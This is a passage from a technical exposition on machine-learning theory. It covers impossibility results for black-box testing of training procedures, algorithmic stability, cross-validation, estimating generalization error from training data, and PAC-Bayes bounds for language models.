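$$\hat R = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L_{S_k}(\hat f^{(k)}).$$

With 1,000 examples and ten blocks, this means ten models, each with 900 training examples and 100 test examples.

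Suppose the tester wants to certify that the procedure's risk is below a threshold $\tau$. The test is valid at level $\alpha$ if, for every procedure and distribution where the risk is $\tau$ or more, it certifies the procedure with probability at most $\alpha$. Its power is the probability that it certifies a procedure whose risk is below $\tau$. A test that ignores the data and certifies at random with probability $\alpha$ is valid and has power $\alpha$, so a useful test needs power much greater than $\alpha$.

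### How little a valid test can certify

Luo and Barber assume that there are infinitely many possible inputs or labels. If the loss has no upper limit, as with the squared error of a numerical prediction, no valid black-box test has power above $\alpha$ for any procedure, however large $N$ is. If the loss is bounded,

$$\text{power} \le \alpha\left(1 + \frac{\tilde\tau - R_{D,n}(A)}{R_D^{\max} - \tilde\tau}\right)^{N/n},$$

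where $R_D^{\max}$ is the largest risk that any function has under $D$, and $\tilde\tau = \tau\,(1 + (1/\alpha - 1)/N)$ is slightly larger than $\tau$. The bound requires $\tilde\tau < R_D^{\max}$.

The proof constructs a bad procedure that the tester will probably mistake for the good one. The test uses finitely many examples, so some possible example $z^*$ almost certainly never occurs while it runs on $A$. Let $A'$ be a procedure that copies $A$ unless its training data contain $z^*$, in which case it returns the worst possible function. Let $D'$ be a distribution that produces $z^*$ with a small probability $c$ and otherwise follows $D$. A training set of $n$ examples from $D'$ lacks $z^*$ with probability $(1-c)^n$, so the risk of $A'$ under $D'$ is about

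$$(1-c)^n R_{D,n}(A) + \left(1-(1-c)^n\right) R_D^{\max}.$$

We choose $c$ just large enough to bring this up to $\tau$, so a valid test certifies $A'$ with probability at most $\alpha$. With probability $(1-c)^N$, $z^*$ does not appear among the tester's $N$ examples, and the test runs exactly as it would with $A$ and $D$. So $(1-c)^N$ times the power cannot exceed $\alpha$. Solving for $c$ gives the bound. The exponent is $N/n$ because $z^*$ has $n$ chances to appear among the procedure's examples and $N$ chances to appear among the tester's.

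With an unbounded loss, $c$ can be as small as we like, because one sufficiently bad model can push the average above $\tau$. The tester then almost never sees $z^*$, so the power stays at $\alpha$.

Luo and Barber illustrate the bounded case with two equally common labels and a function that predicts them perfectly, so $R_D^{\max} = 1$. With a threshold of 0.5, the tester only checks whether the procedure beats a coin flip. For $\alpha = 0.05$ and a procedure with risk 0, the construction needs $(1-c)^n = 1/2$, or $c \approx 0.0007$ for $n = 1{,}000$. A tester with about $n$ examples misses $z^*$ half the time, so its power is at most about $0.05/0.5 = 0.10$, and it fails to certify even this perfect procedure at least about nine times in ten.

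### Why splitting the data is nearly the best test

The simplest test comes close to this limit. The tester splits the data into batches of $n+1$ examples, trains a model on the first $n$ examples of each batch and tests it on the last one. The outcomes are independent, and each is an error with probability $R_{D,n}(A)$, so the tester can compare the number of errors with a binomial distribution.

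A flawless procedure never makes an error, but a procedure with risk 0.5 also gets through $k$ batches without an error with probability $0.5^k$. For up to four batches, this probability is more than 0.05, so a valid test cannot certify every error-free record. In these cases, the test uses a random draw to certify an error-free record with probability $0.05/0.5^k$.

| Batches | Examples needed for $n = 1{,}000$ | Chance that a procedure with risk 0.5 makes no error | Power for a flawless procedure |
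|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,001 | 0.500 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 2,002 | 0.250 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 3,003 | 0.125 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 4,004 | 0.063 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 5,005 | 0.031 | 1 |

For $n = 1{,}000$, the theorem limits every black-box test to a power of 0.102 with one batch of data and 0.818 with four. Resampling only rearranges the examples the tester already has, so it cannot reveal the effect of $z^*$ if $z^*$ is not among them. Splitting is therefore less wasteful than it seems, even though it tests each model on a single example and never reuses data.

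The two theorems match this closely only when there are few batches. To certify a risk below 0.1 with power 0.8 for a procedure whose risk is 0.05, the splitting test needs roughly 180 batches, while the upper bound only rules out tests that use fewer than about 51. A better test may therefore exist. In either case, the tester needs far more data than a single training run uses. Even for a flawless procedure, certifying a risk below 0.1 without fail takes 29 batches, or 1.45 million examples if the procedure trains on 50,000.

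A tester with a fixed amount of data can get more batches by choosing a smaller $n$, but the procedure will probably return worse models from smaller batches, and the certificate will apply to those models.

The theorem limits only guarantees that hold without assumptions about the training code. One can reasonably assume that nobody writes a training program that wrecks the model because of one rare example, and anyone who assumes this can learn a lot from a few successful runs. But a black-box test cannot confirm the assumption.

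### Stability and its two regimes

A natural assumption to add is stability, meaning that removing one training example hardly changes the model's loss. Let $\hat f_n^{-j}$ be the model that the procedure returns, with the same seed, when the $j$-th example is missing. Luo and Barber define

$$\beta_q = \max_{j}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\,\left|\ell(\hat f_n(x), y) - \ell(\hat f_n^{-j}(x), y)\right|^q\right]^{1/q},$$

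where $\ell$ is the loss and $(x,y)$ a new example. For $q = 1$ this is the average change, and for $q = 2$ the root mean square change. For deterministic procedures they show that

$$\mathbb{E}\,\left|L_D(\hat f_n) - R_{D,n}(A)\right| \le 2n\beta_1,$$

and that the root mean square of the same gap is at most $\sqrt{n}\,\beta_2$.

If $\beta_q$ shrinks faster than $n^{-1/q}$, the gap goes to zero as $n$ grows. Nearly all models from the procedure then have the same risk, so a holdout test of one of them answers both questions. This holds for the smallest-threshold rule when inputs are spread evenly over an interval. Removing an example changes the model only if it is the highest one labelled 0. This happens with probability about $1/n$, and the error then rises by about $1/n$, so $\beta_1$ is about $1/n^2$ and the expected gap is at most about $2/n$. For the procedure that swaps its answers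 when the count is odd, $\beta_1$ is about 0.55.

If the tester can assume only an upper bound on $\beta_q$, and that bound is $2B/n^{1/q}$ or more, where $B$ is the largest possible loss, the limit on power is exactly the same as without the assumption. For $n = 10{,}000$ and $q = 1$ with zero-one loss, this covers procedures for which removing an example changes whether a prediction is right only once in 5,000 cases. The construction in the proof still works for procedures this stable because the bad procedure $A'$ differs from $A$ only when $z^*$ is present. Removing a given example therefore makes an extra difference only if that example is $z^*$, which has probability of order $1/n$. There is no range between the two regimes where moderate stability makes testing moderately easier.

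Nor can a tester establish stability by experiment. Kim and Barber (2021), in *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability*, call a procedure $(\epsilon,\delta)$-stable if removing one example changes the prediction at a new input by more than $\epsilon$ with probability at most $\delta$. If $\delta^*$ is the true probability of such a change, the power of any valid black-box test is at most

$$\alpha\left(\frac{1-\delta^*}{1-\delta}\right)^{\kappa},$$

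where $\kappa$ is $N/n$ if there are plenty of unlabelled inputs to test on. With $\alpha = \delta = 0.1$ and $N = n$, even a perfectly stable procedure passes only 11 per cent of the time. With twenty times as much data it passes 82 per cent of the time. Kim and Barber also show that it hardly helps to know that the procedure returns only very simple models, such as constants, because the difficulty lies in how the procedure chooses a model.

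These results assume uncountably many possible inputs or labels. Luo and Barber (2024), in *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?*, extend them to finite sets and limited computing time. Exhaustive search is possible in principle for finite sets, and they conclude that it is essentially the only method that works for every procedure when data are limited. But black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels allow about $10^{236}$ inputs, so exhaustive search is infeasible in practice.

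### Procedures with a known structure

These theorems do not apply to a tester who knows how the procedure works. The standard example is the $k$-nearest-neighbour rule, which labels a new input by a vote of the $k$ training examples closest to it. Removing an example can change the vote only if it is one of those $k$. All $n$ examples are equally likely to be among them, so the probability that the removed example is one of them is $k/n$ for every distribution, apart from ties. With five neighbours and 10,000 examples, removing one example changes a prediction with probability at most 1 in 2,000.

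This figure is still of order $1/n$, so stability alone would not be enough to make testing possible. Knowing that the rule is local helps, because an example $z^*$ can then only affect predictions near itself, which excludes the bad procedure in the proof. Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger (2025) point out in *The Structure of Cross-Validation Error* that work from the late 1970s already gave guarantees, under any distribution, for leave-one-out estimates (cross-validation with one example per block) of such local rules. *Theoretical analysis of cross-validation for estimating the risk* (2015) extends the analysis to leaving out several examples at a time and derives how fast the estimate approaches the risk of the nearest-neighbour rule.

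For a procedure that nobody can analyse, stability can be built in. Barber and Samworth (2026), in *Algorithmic stability via ensembling*, study procedures that average the outputs of many runs on altered data, for instance on random subsamples or with added noise. Their bound on how much the average changes holds for any underlying procedure and for many kinds of change to the data, including the corruption of some examples. It builds on a result of Soloff and colleagues about deleting one example. If the outputs lie between 0 and 1 and each run sees a random share $p$ of the $n$ examples, the mean squared change after a deletion is at most

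$$\frac{p}{4(n-1)(1-p)}.$$

For $p = 1/2$ and $n = 10{,}000$, the root mean square change is at most 0.005. If the loss is the distance between output and label, Luo and Barber's bound $\sqrt{n}\,\beta_2$ then limits the typical gap between model risk and procedure risk to at most about $\tfrac12\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. This is 0.5 for $p = 1/2$, which is useless, but 0.05 for $p = 0.01$. Choosing $p = 0.01$ therefore brings the two risks close together for any underlying procedure, but each run then trains on only a hundredth of the data. The guarantee also applies only to the averaged output, so if the user rounds it to a label, the label can still flip.

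### Evidence that a training method works

Cross-validation remains the usual evidence when data are scarce. Recent work by Nachum and colleagues studies its worst-case mean squared error as an estimate of the risk of the model trained on all $n$ examples. With $K$ blocks, this error is at least of order $\sqrt{K}/n$ for every procedure that minimises training error, whereas testing on $n$ fresh examples would give $1/n$. For some procedures it is of order $K/n$, which is no better than testing on a single block. Using more blocks can therefore make the estimate worse, even though it leaves more data for training.

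Luo and Barber prove that the same limit on power applies to claims that one method beats another. Such comparisons can fail even for the easier question in *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation* (Bayle, Janson and Mackey, 2025), which concerns only the models that cross-validation actually trained. Bayle and colleagues study the Lasso, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients and sets many of them to zero. Cross-validation gives accurate confidence intervals for the error of one Lasso fit, but its intervals for the difference in error between two fits with slightly different penalties contain the true value much less often than they should. The two fits become more alike as the number of examples $n$ grows, so the variance of the difference between their losses falls in proportion to $1/n^2$. The effect of replacing one training example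 shrinks too slowly relative to that variance, so collecting more data does not solve the problem. Bayle and colleagues prove this for well-behaved data from a linear model, so the failure is hard to attribute to unusual data.

Many comparisons of neural networks use only one training run per method. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of fine-tuning language models, acknowledges that its own earlier comparisons did too, on the assumption that a second run would give the same score. When the study repeated the training with different seeds, scores varied between runs by roughly twice the sampling error that researchers usually report. *The FID Lottery* (2026) trained an image generator with 25 seeds and found that retraining moved its quality score 3.2 times as much as drawing new images from the same model. According to *On the importance of multiple training seeds for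 evaluating machine unlearning* (2025), researchers testing methods for removing the influence of selected data from a model often repeat the removal up to ten times but start from the same trained model each time.

Running more seeds takes computing time but no extra data, so a tester can measure the variation between seeds as precisely as the computing budget allows. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) uses a public collection of 1,000 training runs of one small network that differ only in the seed. If 59 runs on the same data set all succeed, the tester can state with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 5 per cent of seeds fail. But this holds only for that data set. The procedure that swaps its answers does not use its seed, so it would pass all 59 runs whenever the count was even.

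Varying the data set as well is feasible when $n$ is small. *A Tale of Two Variances* (2026) draws 50 training sets at each of several sizes from 10 to 2,000. If the sets don't overlap, this takes 500 examples at the smallest size and 100,000 at the largest. A developer who trains one large model on nearly all the available data has an $N/n$ close to 1 and cannot do this at full size. The developer can test the method on smaller data sets, but then has to assume that the method's performance changes smoothly with the amount of data. Luo and Barber cite Thomas Dietterich, who held in a 1998 paper that any answer to such questions must rely on this assumption.

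## Estimating a model's error from its training data alone

A developer who has trained on every available example has no holdout set and must estimate the model's error from the training data and the model itself. This works if the model is one of the 1,001 thresholds, because uniform convergence keeps the training error close to the true error once there are a few thousand examples. For a large neural network, the same guarantee would need far more examples than anyone has, so researchers have looked for another quantity, computed from the data and the weights, that would give the true error. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves that in many settings no such quantity exists.

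### Estimability

A hypothesis class $H$ is estimable to within $\epsilon$ from $n$ examples, with confidence $1-\delta$, if there is a function $E$ such that, for every procedure $A$ that returns members of $H$ and every realisable distribution $D$,

$$\Pr_S\left[\,|E(A(S), S) - L_D(A(S))| < \epsilon\,\right] \ge 1 - \delta.$$

The estimator $E$ receives the model and the data set, but neither the procedure nor the distribution.

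The definition is closely related to generalisation bounds, which are guarantees of the form

$$L_D(A(S)) \le L_S(A(S)) + C(A(S), S),$$

where $C$ is some measure of complexity, such as the size of the weights. A bound that holds for every procedure and distribution, and is always close to the true error, is an estimator. Conversely, adding $\epsilon$ to an estimator that is accurate to within $\epsilon$ gives a bound that is at most $2\epsilon$ too high.

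### Two histories behind the same model

Take again the class of all $2^{1000}$ functions on the inputs 1 to 1,000, where 500 examples drawn uniformly at random leave about 607 inputs unseen. Suppose someone presents a model $h$ that fits all 500. It could have been produced in two ways.

- The target is $h$ itself, and the procedure returns $h$ whenever $h$ fits the data. The true error is 0.
- The procedure picked $h$ at random from all the functions that fit the data. The model is then wrong on about half of the 607 missing inputs, so its true error is about 0.30.

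If the target is a random member of the class, both histories produce each pair of data set and model with the same probability, so no calculation on the pair can determine which history produced it. An estimate of 0.15 is off by 0.15 in either case, and any other estimate is off by more in one of them.

Gastpar and colleagues prove this for every class of large VC dimension $d$ and every $n \le d/2$. Their theorem gives an unavoidable error of about

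$$\frac{d-n}{4d},$$

which is 1/8 at $n = d/2$. This is slightly less than the 0.15 above because the theorem counts only $d - n$ inputs as missing, as if no input occurred twice. The failure is not confined to a few contrived cases. Every estimator fails on at least 49 per cent of the combinations of procedure and distribution in one of the two histories.

Valid bounds are often loose for the same reason. A bound that holds in the second history must be about 0.30 or more for $h$ and $S$, so it has the same value when $h$ is perfect. In 2020 Jiang and colleagues tested more than a dozen published bounds on trained networks and found none that was consistently close to the true error.

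### When the estimator knows the procedure

The two histories involve different procedures, so telling the estimator which one was used sometimes helps. For example, if a procedure ignores its data and always returns the same function, the training error is an excellent estimate, because the function does not depend on the examples.

Estimating a model's error from its training data alone does not always work, and parity functions are an example. A parity function on bit strings selects some positions and outputs 1 if an odd number of the selected bits are 1. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all strings. If the inputs are uniformly random and the target is a parity function, a model that is also a parity function is therefore either perfect or wrong half the time.

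Suppose the inputs are strings of 11 bits and the procedure receives ten examples. It returns a parity function that ignores the last bit whenever one fits the data. In about 29 per cent of data sets, the first ten bits of the ten inputs are linearly independent, meaning that none of these ten-bit strings is a sum of others modulo 2. Whatever the labels are, exactly two parity functions then fit the data, one that uses the last bit and one that ignores it, and the procedure returns the latter. If all parity functions are equally likely to be the target, this model has an error of 0 or 1/2 with equal probability. Any estimate, even one made with knowledge of the procedure's code, is off by at least 1/4 in one of the two cases. Across all data sets, the estimate is therefore off by at least 1/4 at least 14 per cent of the time.

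Gastpar and colleagues prove that the same figures hold for any number of bits, as long as there are fewer examples than bits and the procedure has a comparable preference. For deterministic procedures with at least six examples, the 14 per cent rises to 32 per cent. With 11 labels instead of two, and arithmetic modulo 11, a wrong model has an error of 10/11, and every estimate is off by about 0.45 in more than 40 per cent of cases. Choosing between 0 and 10/11 by coin flip would be wrong half the time.

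The general theorem describes a trade-off between learning part of a class well and being able to estimate the resulting error. Suppose that no procedure can learn the whole class to error $\alpha$ from $n$ examples, that a particular procedure learns part of it to error $\epsilon$, and that data from this part often look just like data from the rest. Every estimator of the procedure's error is then off by more than $(\alpha - \epsilon)/2$ with a probability that depends on how often the two kinds of data look alike. This bound grows as the procedure does better on the part it learns, and a procedure that ignores its data avoids the problem only because it learns nothing.

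Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show in *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?* that any class of sufficiently large VC dimension $d$ contains a set of functions for which error estimation fails on small samples. If a procedure returns a member of this set whenever one fits the data, and has at most $\sqrt{d}/10$ examples, every estimator is off by at least 1/4 with probability at least 1/6. They also show that a procedure is estimable if its loss hardly changes when a block of examples is removed. One can train a second model without the block, measure its error on the block, and use the result as the estimate for the original model. It is not known what happens between $\sqrt{d}$ and $d$ examples, and nobody has found a single quantity that determines whether a procedure is estimable.

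### What the impossibility results mean for neural networks

Gastpar and colleagues conclude that anyone who proposes a bound for networks with many more parameters than examples should state the distributions for which it is meant to be tight, or assume something about the training method that rules out the trade-off. They argue that the parity example is relevant to real training because simple networks can represent parity functions, and stochastic gradient descent provably learns suitable subsets of these functions on some architectures.

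They also set out three ways others might disagree. Their definition of the overparameterised setting requires a collection of distributions that no procedure can learn from $n$ examples, rather than a certain number of parameters, and one can doubt that the tasks people care about form such a collection. People can also disagree about which published bounds depend only on the model and the data, as the theorem about the two histories requires. Finally, users with one network and one task may not care whether a bound is tight for others, since they can often easily check whether it is tight for theirs.

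The last objection seems right for anyone who wants to use a particular bound. The theorem averages over all labellings, as the no-free-lunch argument does. Gastpar and colleagues apply it to a fixed collection of natural images, half of them in the training data, and conclude that any estimator fails "without any assumption on the relation between the images and their labels". Real labels are strongly related to the images, so the theorem does not rule out accurate estimates on real tasks. But their accuracy must depend on an assumption about the task or the training method that the training data alone cannot confirm.

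### Training error and leave-one-out

Feldman, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events*, study which estimators work when the training procedure is known. The data set and the procedure together determine the region of inputs that the model mislabels, and the goal is to estimate the probability of that region. They judge an estimator by its mean squared error under the worst-case distribution.

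For training error, this is at most of order $(d+1)/n$, where $d$ is the VC dimension of the set of regions the procedure can produce from $n$ examples. Training error is therefore a good estimator whenever $d$ is much smaller than $n$.

The leave-one-out estimate $\hat p_{\text{loo}}(S)$ comes from cross-validation with one example per block. It is the share of training rounds in which the model trained in that round mislabels the example left out.

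For the six examples in the first section, the smallest-threshold rule returns $h_{412}$ unless $(411, 0)$ is left out. Without that example, it returns $h_{306}$, which mislabels 411, so the leave-one-out estimate is 1/6, or about 0.17. This is close to the rule's average error of 0.14 but far above $h_{412}$'s own error of 0.038.

The estimate improves with more data if the procedure is stable. In terms of $\beta_1$, the average change in loss after the removal of one example, Feldman and colleagues restate a classical result as

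$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat p_{\text{loo}}(S) - L_D(A(S)))^2\right] \le \frac{1}{2n} + 3\beta_1,$$

for procedures that do not depend on the order of the examples. For the threshold rule, whose $\beta_1$ is about $1/n^2$ with evenly spread inputs, the typical error of the estimate is at most about 0.007 with 10,000 examples.

Without stability, the leave-one-out estimate can be completely wrong. Suppose every input has the label 0, and a training procedure returns the constant 1 after an even number of examples and the constant 0 after an odd number. With 1,000 examples, the model is always wrong, so its training error of 1 equals its true error. Leave-one-out trains on 999 examples each time, always gets a perfect model, and gives an estimate of 0.

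### A classifier with memorised exceptions

Training error is an unreliable estimate of error on new inputs when a predictor memorises its training examples. Feldman and colleagues consider a predictor that combines a base classifier with a stored list of the training examples. It returns the stored label for any input on the list and the base classifier's answer for any other input. Deployed systems have a similar structure when engineers add corrections for specific mistakes to an existing model.

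If each input has only one correct label, this predictor's training error is always 0. Its true error is the probability that a new input is missing from the training data and the base classifier is wrong on it. Leave-one-out would require training the base classifier $n$ times, and its guarantee does not cover an unstable base classifier.

The hybrid estimator of Feldman and colleagues needs only one training run. Take these ten examples:

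$$(120,0),\ (230,1),\ (305,0),\ (411,0),\ (498,1),\ (560,1),\ (640,1),\ (777,0),\ (777,0),\ (902,1).$$

No threshold fits all ten examples. The thresholds from 412 to 498 make the fewest mistakes, so the extended smallest-threshold rule returns $h_{412}$ as the base classifier. This classifier mislabels three examples: the one at 230 and both copies of 777.

The calculation has two parts. The probability of the region where $h_{412}$ is wrong is about 3/10, its training error. Some of that region is harmless because the predictor has memorised the inputs in it. To estimate the probability of the memorised part, we keep $h_{412}$ fixed, remove each example in turn and count the mislabelled examples whose input still occurs in the remaining data. Only the two copies of 777 qualify, which gives 2/10. The difference is the estimate for the whole predictor:

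$$\frac{3}{10} - \frac{2}{10} = \frac{1}{10}.$$

More simply, the hybrid estimate is the share of examples that the base classifier mislabels and whose input occurs exactly once. Only $(230, 1)$ meets both conditions, so the estimate is 1/10. Full leave-one-out would retrain ten times and give 3/10, because removing the example at 305 or 411 moves the threshold enough to mislabel it. Ten examples are too few for either estimate to be reliable.

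If the base classifier were wrong on every input, the hybrid estimate would be the share of examples whose input occurs only once. This is the Good–Turing estimator, which I. J. Good published in 1953 to estimate the probability that the next observation is something new, such as an unseen species.

When the base classifier comes from a class of VC dimension $d$, the mean squared error of the hybrid is at most of order

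$$\frac{d \ln(en/d)}{n}$$

for every distribution and every fixed labelling of the inputs, including labellings that no function in the class comes close to. For thresholds and 10,000 examples, the square root of this expression is about 0.03, apart from a constant that Feldman and colleagues do not specify. A similar bound replaces the VC dimension with the amount of information that the base classifier's error region carries about the data set.

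The hybrid can be inaccurate even when the base classifier's training error is close to its true error. Feldman and colleagues construct a base learner that checks whether the data ensure this closeness. If they do, it outputs a classifier that is wrong exactly on the inputs that occur once in the data. The memorised list corrects every mistake, so the whole predictor is perfect, but the hybrid still counts all of those inputs as errors and can give an estimate of about 0.37. There is also no guarantee yet for systems in which a memorised exception corrects similar inputs too, as happens in many practical systems.

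### A case that no estimator can handle

Some procedures are not estimable at all, even though they are simple and completely known. Suppose each example has 1,025 yes-or-no attributes, and a procedure chooses the attribute that agrees with the label most often in ten training examples, taking the first if several tie. The model it produces predicts that the label equals the chosen attribute.

Suppose also that one attribute always agrees with the label, while each of the other 1,024 agrees or disagrees by coin flip. Each of those 1,024 has a 1 in 1,024 chance of agreeing with all ten labels, and the probability that exactly one does is about 0.37. In that case, two attributes match the training data perfectly, and if the good one is equally likely to be at any position, the data give no way to tell which it is. The model's true error is then 0 or 1/2 with equal probability. The best estimate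 is 1/4, which is off by 1/4 in either case.

Collecting more examples resolves this case, but the problem returns if the number of attributes grows with the data. Feldman and colleagues prove that with $2^n + 1$ attributes and $n$ examples, no estimator has a mean squared error below 1/64. This construction needs an enormous number of possible inputs. Another, based on a random collection of sets, needs only $2n^2$, but its lower bound on the error is smaller, at 1/576. Training error is always a reliable estimate when the number of possible inputs is much smaller than $n$, but it is not known what happens between that and $2n^2$.

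### Random labels and the limits of uniform convergence

In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image classifiers on data with randomly assigned labels. The networks still reached a training error of practically zero. On new images with ten equally likely random labels, no model can have an error below 90 per cent. Networks of the same design trained on the real labels have the same training error but label most new images correctly. An upper bound on the true error that depends only on the architecture, the number of examples and the training error has the same value in both cases, so it must be at least 90 per cent even for the real labels. Feldman and colleagues cite this work and note that even with real labels, the gap between training and true error is often above 20 per cent.

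A training method may never return most of the functions that a network can represent, so one response was to seek a better bound by applying uniform convergence only to the functions it does return. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* examines the smallest set one could use, which contains only the models that the method is likely to return on data from the actual distribution, and finds examples where uniform convergence fails even over this set.

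In one of them, each input consists of a signal that determines the label and a long string of random noise. Gradient descent produces a linear classifier that depends on both the signal and the noise in its training inputs. New noise has almost nothing in common with the old noise, so the classifier's true error is close to zero. Reversing the sign of the noise in every training input gives a data set that is just as probable as the original, yet the classifier mislabels nearly all of it. Uniform convergence requires the error on a single data set to be close to the true error for every model that training might return, including the one trained on the reversed data. The bound is therefore close to 1, even though all these models have a true error close to zero.

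In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) cite several such negative results and about as many encouraging ones, and they think it is still unclear whether bounds of this kind explain practical networks.

### Bounds from short descriptions

Most of the encouraging results come from the PAC-Bayes approach, which starts by assigning each function a prior probability before anyone sees the data. In the simplest version, the prior comes from a code that describes each function $h$ by a string of $c(h)$ bits, where no string is the beginning of another. The numbers $2^{-c(h)}$ then add up to at most 1. We can allow each function its own probability of a misleading data set, $\delta\,2^{-c(h)}$, and apply Hoeffding's inequality to each. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every function satisfies

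$$L_D(h) \le L_S(h) + \sqrt{\frac{c(h)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The bound requires only that $h$ have a short description. It does not depend on how training found $h$ or on how many other functions the network could represent. With 50,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, a margin of 0.1 allows a description of about 1,440 bits, or 180 bytes. The network with one million 16-bit parameters takes 16 million bits to write down directly, which gives a useless margin of about 10.5.

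The code has to be fixed before anyone sees the data. Ebtekar and colleagues show why with an unknown function on the numbers 0 to 18, computed modulo 19, that maps 4, 8 and 11 to themselves. Both $x$ and $x^3 - 4x^2 - 6x + 9$ fit these values, but they disagree at 0. The first belongs to the class of functions of the form $ax + b$, and the second to the class of the form $x^3 - 4x^2 + ax + b$. Each class contains 361 functions, but the guarantee no longer applies if someone picks the cubic class after seeing the data, because they have made the class fit the data.

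*Non-vacuous* is the usual term for a bound better than random guessing. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) credits Dziugaite and Roy with such a bound in 2017. It was for a three-layer network on handwritten digits, with random weights drawn from a distribution they chose to minimise the bound. In 2024, Lotfi and colleagues obtained non-vacuous bounds for large language models, but these hold for compressed versions, such as a copy of LLaMA 2 with two bits per parameter, and may not hold for the original models.

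### How close the bounds come for language models

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Lotfi and colleagues at first treated whole documents as the independent examples. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, point out that models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents, so this approach required compressing the models by a factor of more than 100, which ruined their performance.

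Finzi and colleagues bound the loss per token instead. Their bound exceeds the training loss by

$$\kappa \ln V + \Sigma\sqrt{\kappa} + \sqrt{2\kappa} + \text{(loss added by rounding the weights)},$$

where $V$ is the number of different tokens, $\Sigma$ measures how much the loss varies from token to token, and $\kappa$ is approximately the description length of the model, in units of $\ln 2$ per bit, divided by the number of training tokens. They work through typical values. With 20 training tokens per parameter and three bits per parameter, $\kappa$ is about 1/9. For $V = 50{,}000$, the four terms are about 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1, or 1.8 in total. The training loss is about 2, so the bound is about 3.8. A loss of 2 corresponds to choosing among about 7 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 3.8 to choosing among about 45.

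The actual difference between training loss and loss on new text is usually very small when a model sees each text only once or a few times, so nearly all of the 1.8 is slack. The bound also gives no guarantee for new documents, because it keeps every context from the training text and redraws only the next token. It applies to a version of the model with rounded weights and slightly smoothed probabilities.

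For two small models, *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports bounds that are further from the measured loss. The table gives all losses in bits per token.

| Model | Measured loss | Bound | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical model in the estimate of Finzi and colleagues | 2.9 | 5.5 | 15.6 |
| GPT-2 Small | 7.37 | 14.84 | 15.62 |
| Gemma-2B | 6.43 | 13.60 | 17.97 |

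The figures for GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2B use a calibration set of 200,000. With 32,000, the bound for GPT-2 Small rises to 20.11, which is worse than guessing.

Bounds for fine-tuning can be much tighter, because they only require a description of the change to the model. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, bound the probability that the fine-tuned model answers a new question correctly, which matters more directly to users. They study training in which a program checks each answer and the model is rewarded for correct ones. They start from Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about four billion parameters.

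Zhu and colleagues first fine-tune a copy of the model in the ordinary way. They then train a second copy to imitate the first while adjusting only a few numbers, and round each of these to one of five levels. A language model's answers are partly random, which the standard bound does not allow for, so they draw the random numbers separately from the model. The answer is then a fixed function of the question, the random numbers and the change to the model.

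They obtained bounds for mathematics, programming, general knowledge and translating questions into database queries. In all four areas, the guaranteed accuracy is 9 to 51 per cent above the accuracy of the starting model and 6 to 11 per cent below the measured accuracy of the compressed model. In mathematics, with 456,285 training questions, a penalty of 7 to 8 percentage points for the description length implies that the change to the model takes roughly 5,000 to 8,000 bits to describe, about a kilobyte at most. Ordinary fine-tuning changes far more numbers, and its bound is vacuous.

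These guarantees cover the compressed model, which keeps 84 to 97 per cent of the ordinary model's accuracy. They assume that later questions come from the same distribution as the training questions. Zhu and colleagues name this as a limitation, and add that nobody has shown that such strong compression works for much larger models. The guarantees also require that the starting model does not depend on the training questions. That is hard to confirm for competition problems that have long been public, since the starting model may have been trained on them.

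A small holdout set would be a better check. By Hoeffding's inequality, testing on 1,000 unseen questions guarantees, with 95 per cent confidence, that the true accuracy is at most 3.9 percentage points below the measured accuracy. This guarantee applies to the ordinary, uncompressed model. Training-data bounds are useful for certification mainly when every labelled example is needed for training.

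These bounds are also meant to explain why training works. Gastpar and colleagues argue that a holdout measurement gives little insight into why a procedure generalises, whereas a good bound predicts when it will. The formula of Finzi and colleagues predicts that, if the ratio of parameters to training tokens stays fixed, the generalisation gap should shrink as models grow, because the loss varies less from token to token and rounding the weights does less damage. Ebtekar and colleagues reply that a short description guarantees that a model performs about as well on new data as on its training data, but does not explain why a model with a short description fits the training data in the first place.

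## Testing whether the data meet the learner's assumptions

Most of the guarantees so far hold for every input distribution. For many classes, however, all known fast learning procedures have guarantees for only one distribution, such as the Gaussian, or a narrow family of distributions. Anyone who uses such a procedure needs to know whether the data fit the assumption.

The standard example is the class of half-spaces. A half-space labels an input $x$ with $n$ coordinates as 1 if $v \cdot x \ge \theta$, for some fixed vector $v$ and number $\theta$, and as 0 otherwise. The VC dimension is only $n+1$, so learning takes few examples, but it is computationally hard. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2022), in *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms*, note that in the agnostic setting, decades of research have not produced an algorithm that runs in less than exponential time in $n$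 for arbitrary distributions. If the inputs follow the standard Gaussian distribution, time $n^{\tilde O(1/\epsilon^2)}$ is enough, which is polynomial in $n$ for a fixed $\epsilon$. The tilde hides logarithmic factors.

If the inputs are not Gaussian, the proof no longer applies, and the model may be far worse than the best half-space. A holdout set measures only the model's error, so it cannot show how much better the best half-space would do. An error of 0.25 may mean that every half-space does about as badly, or that the learner missed a nearly perfect one. This problem does not arise in the realisable setting, where the best error is known to be zero.

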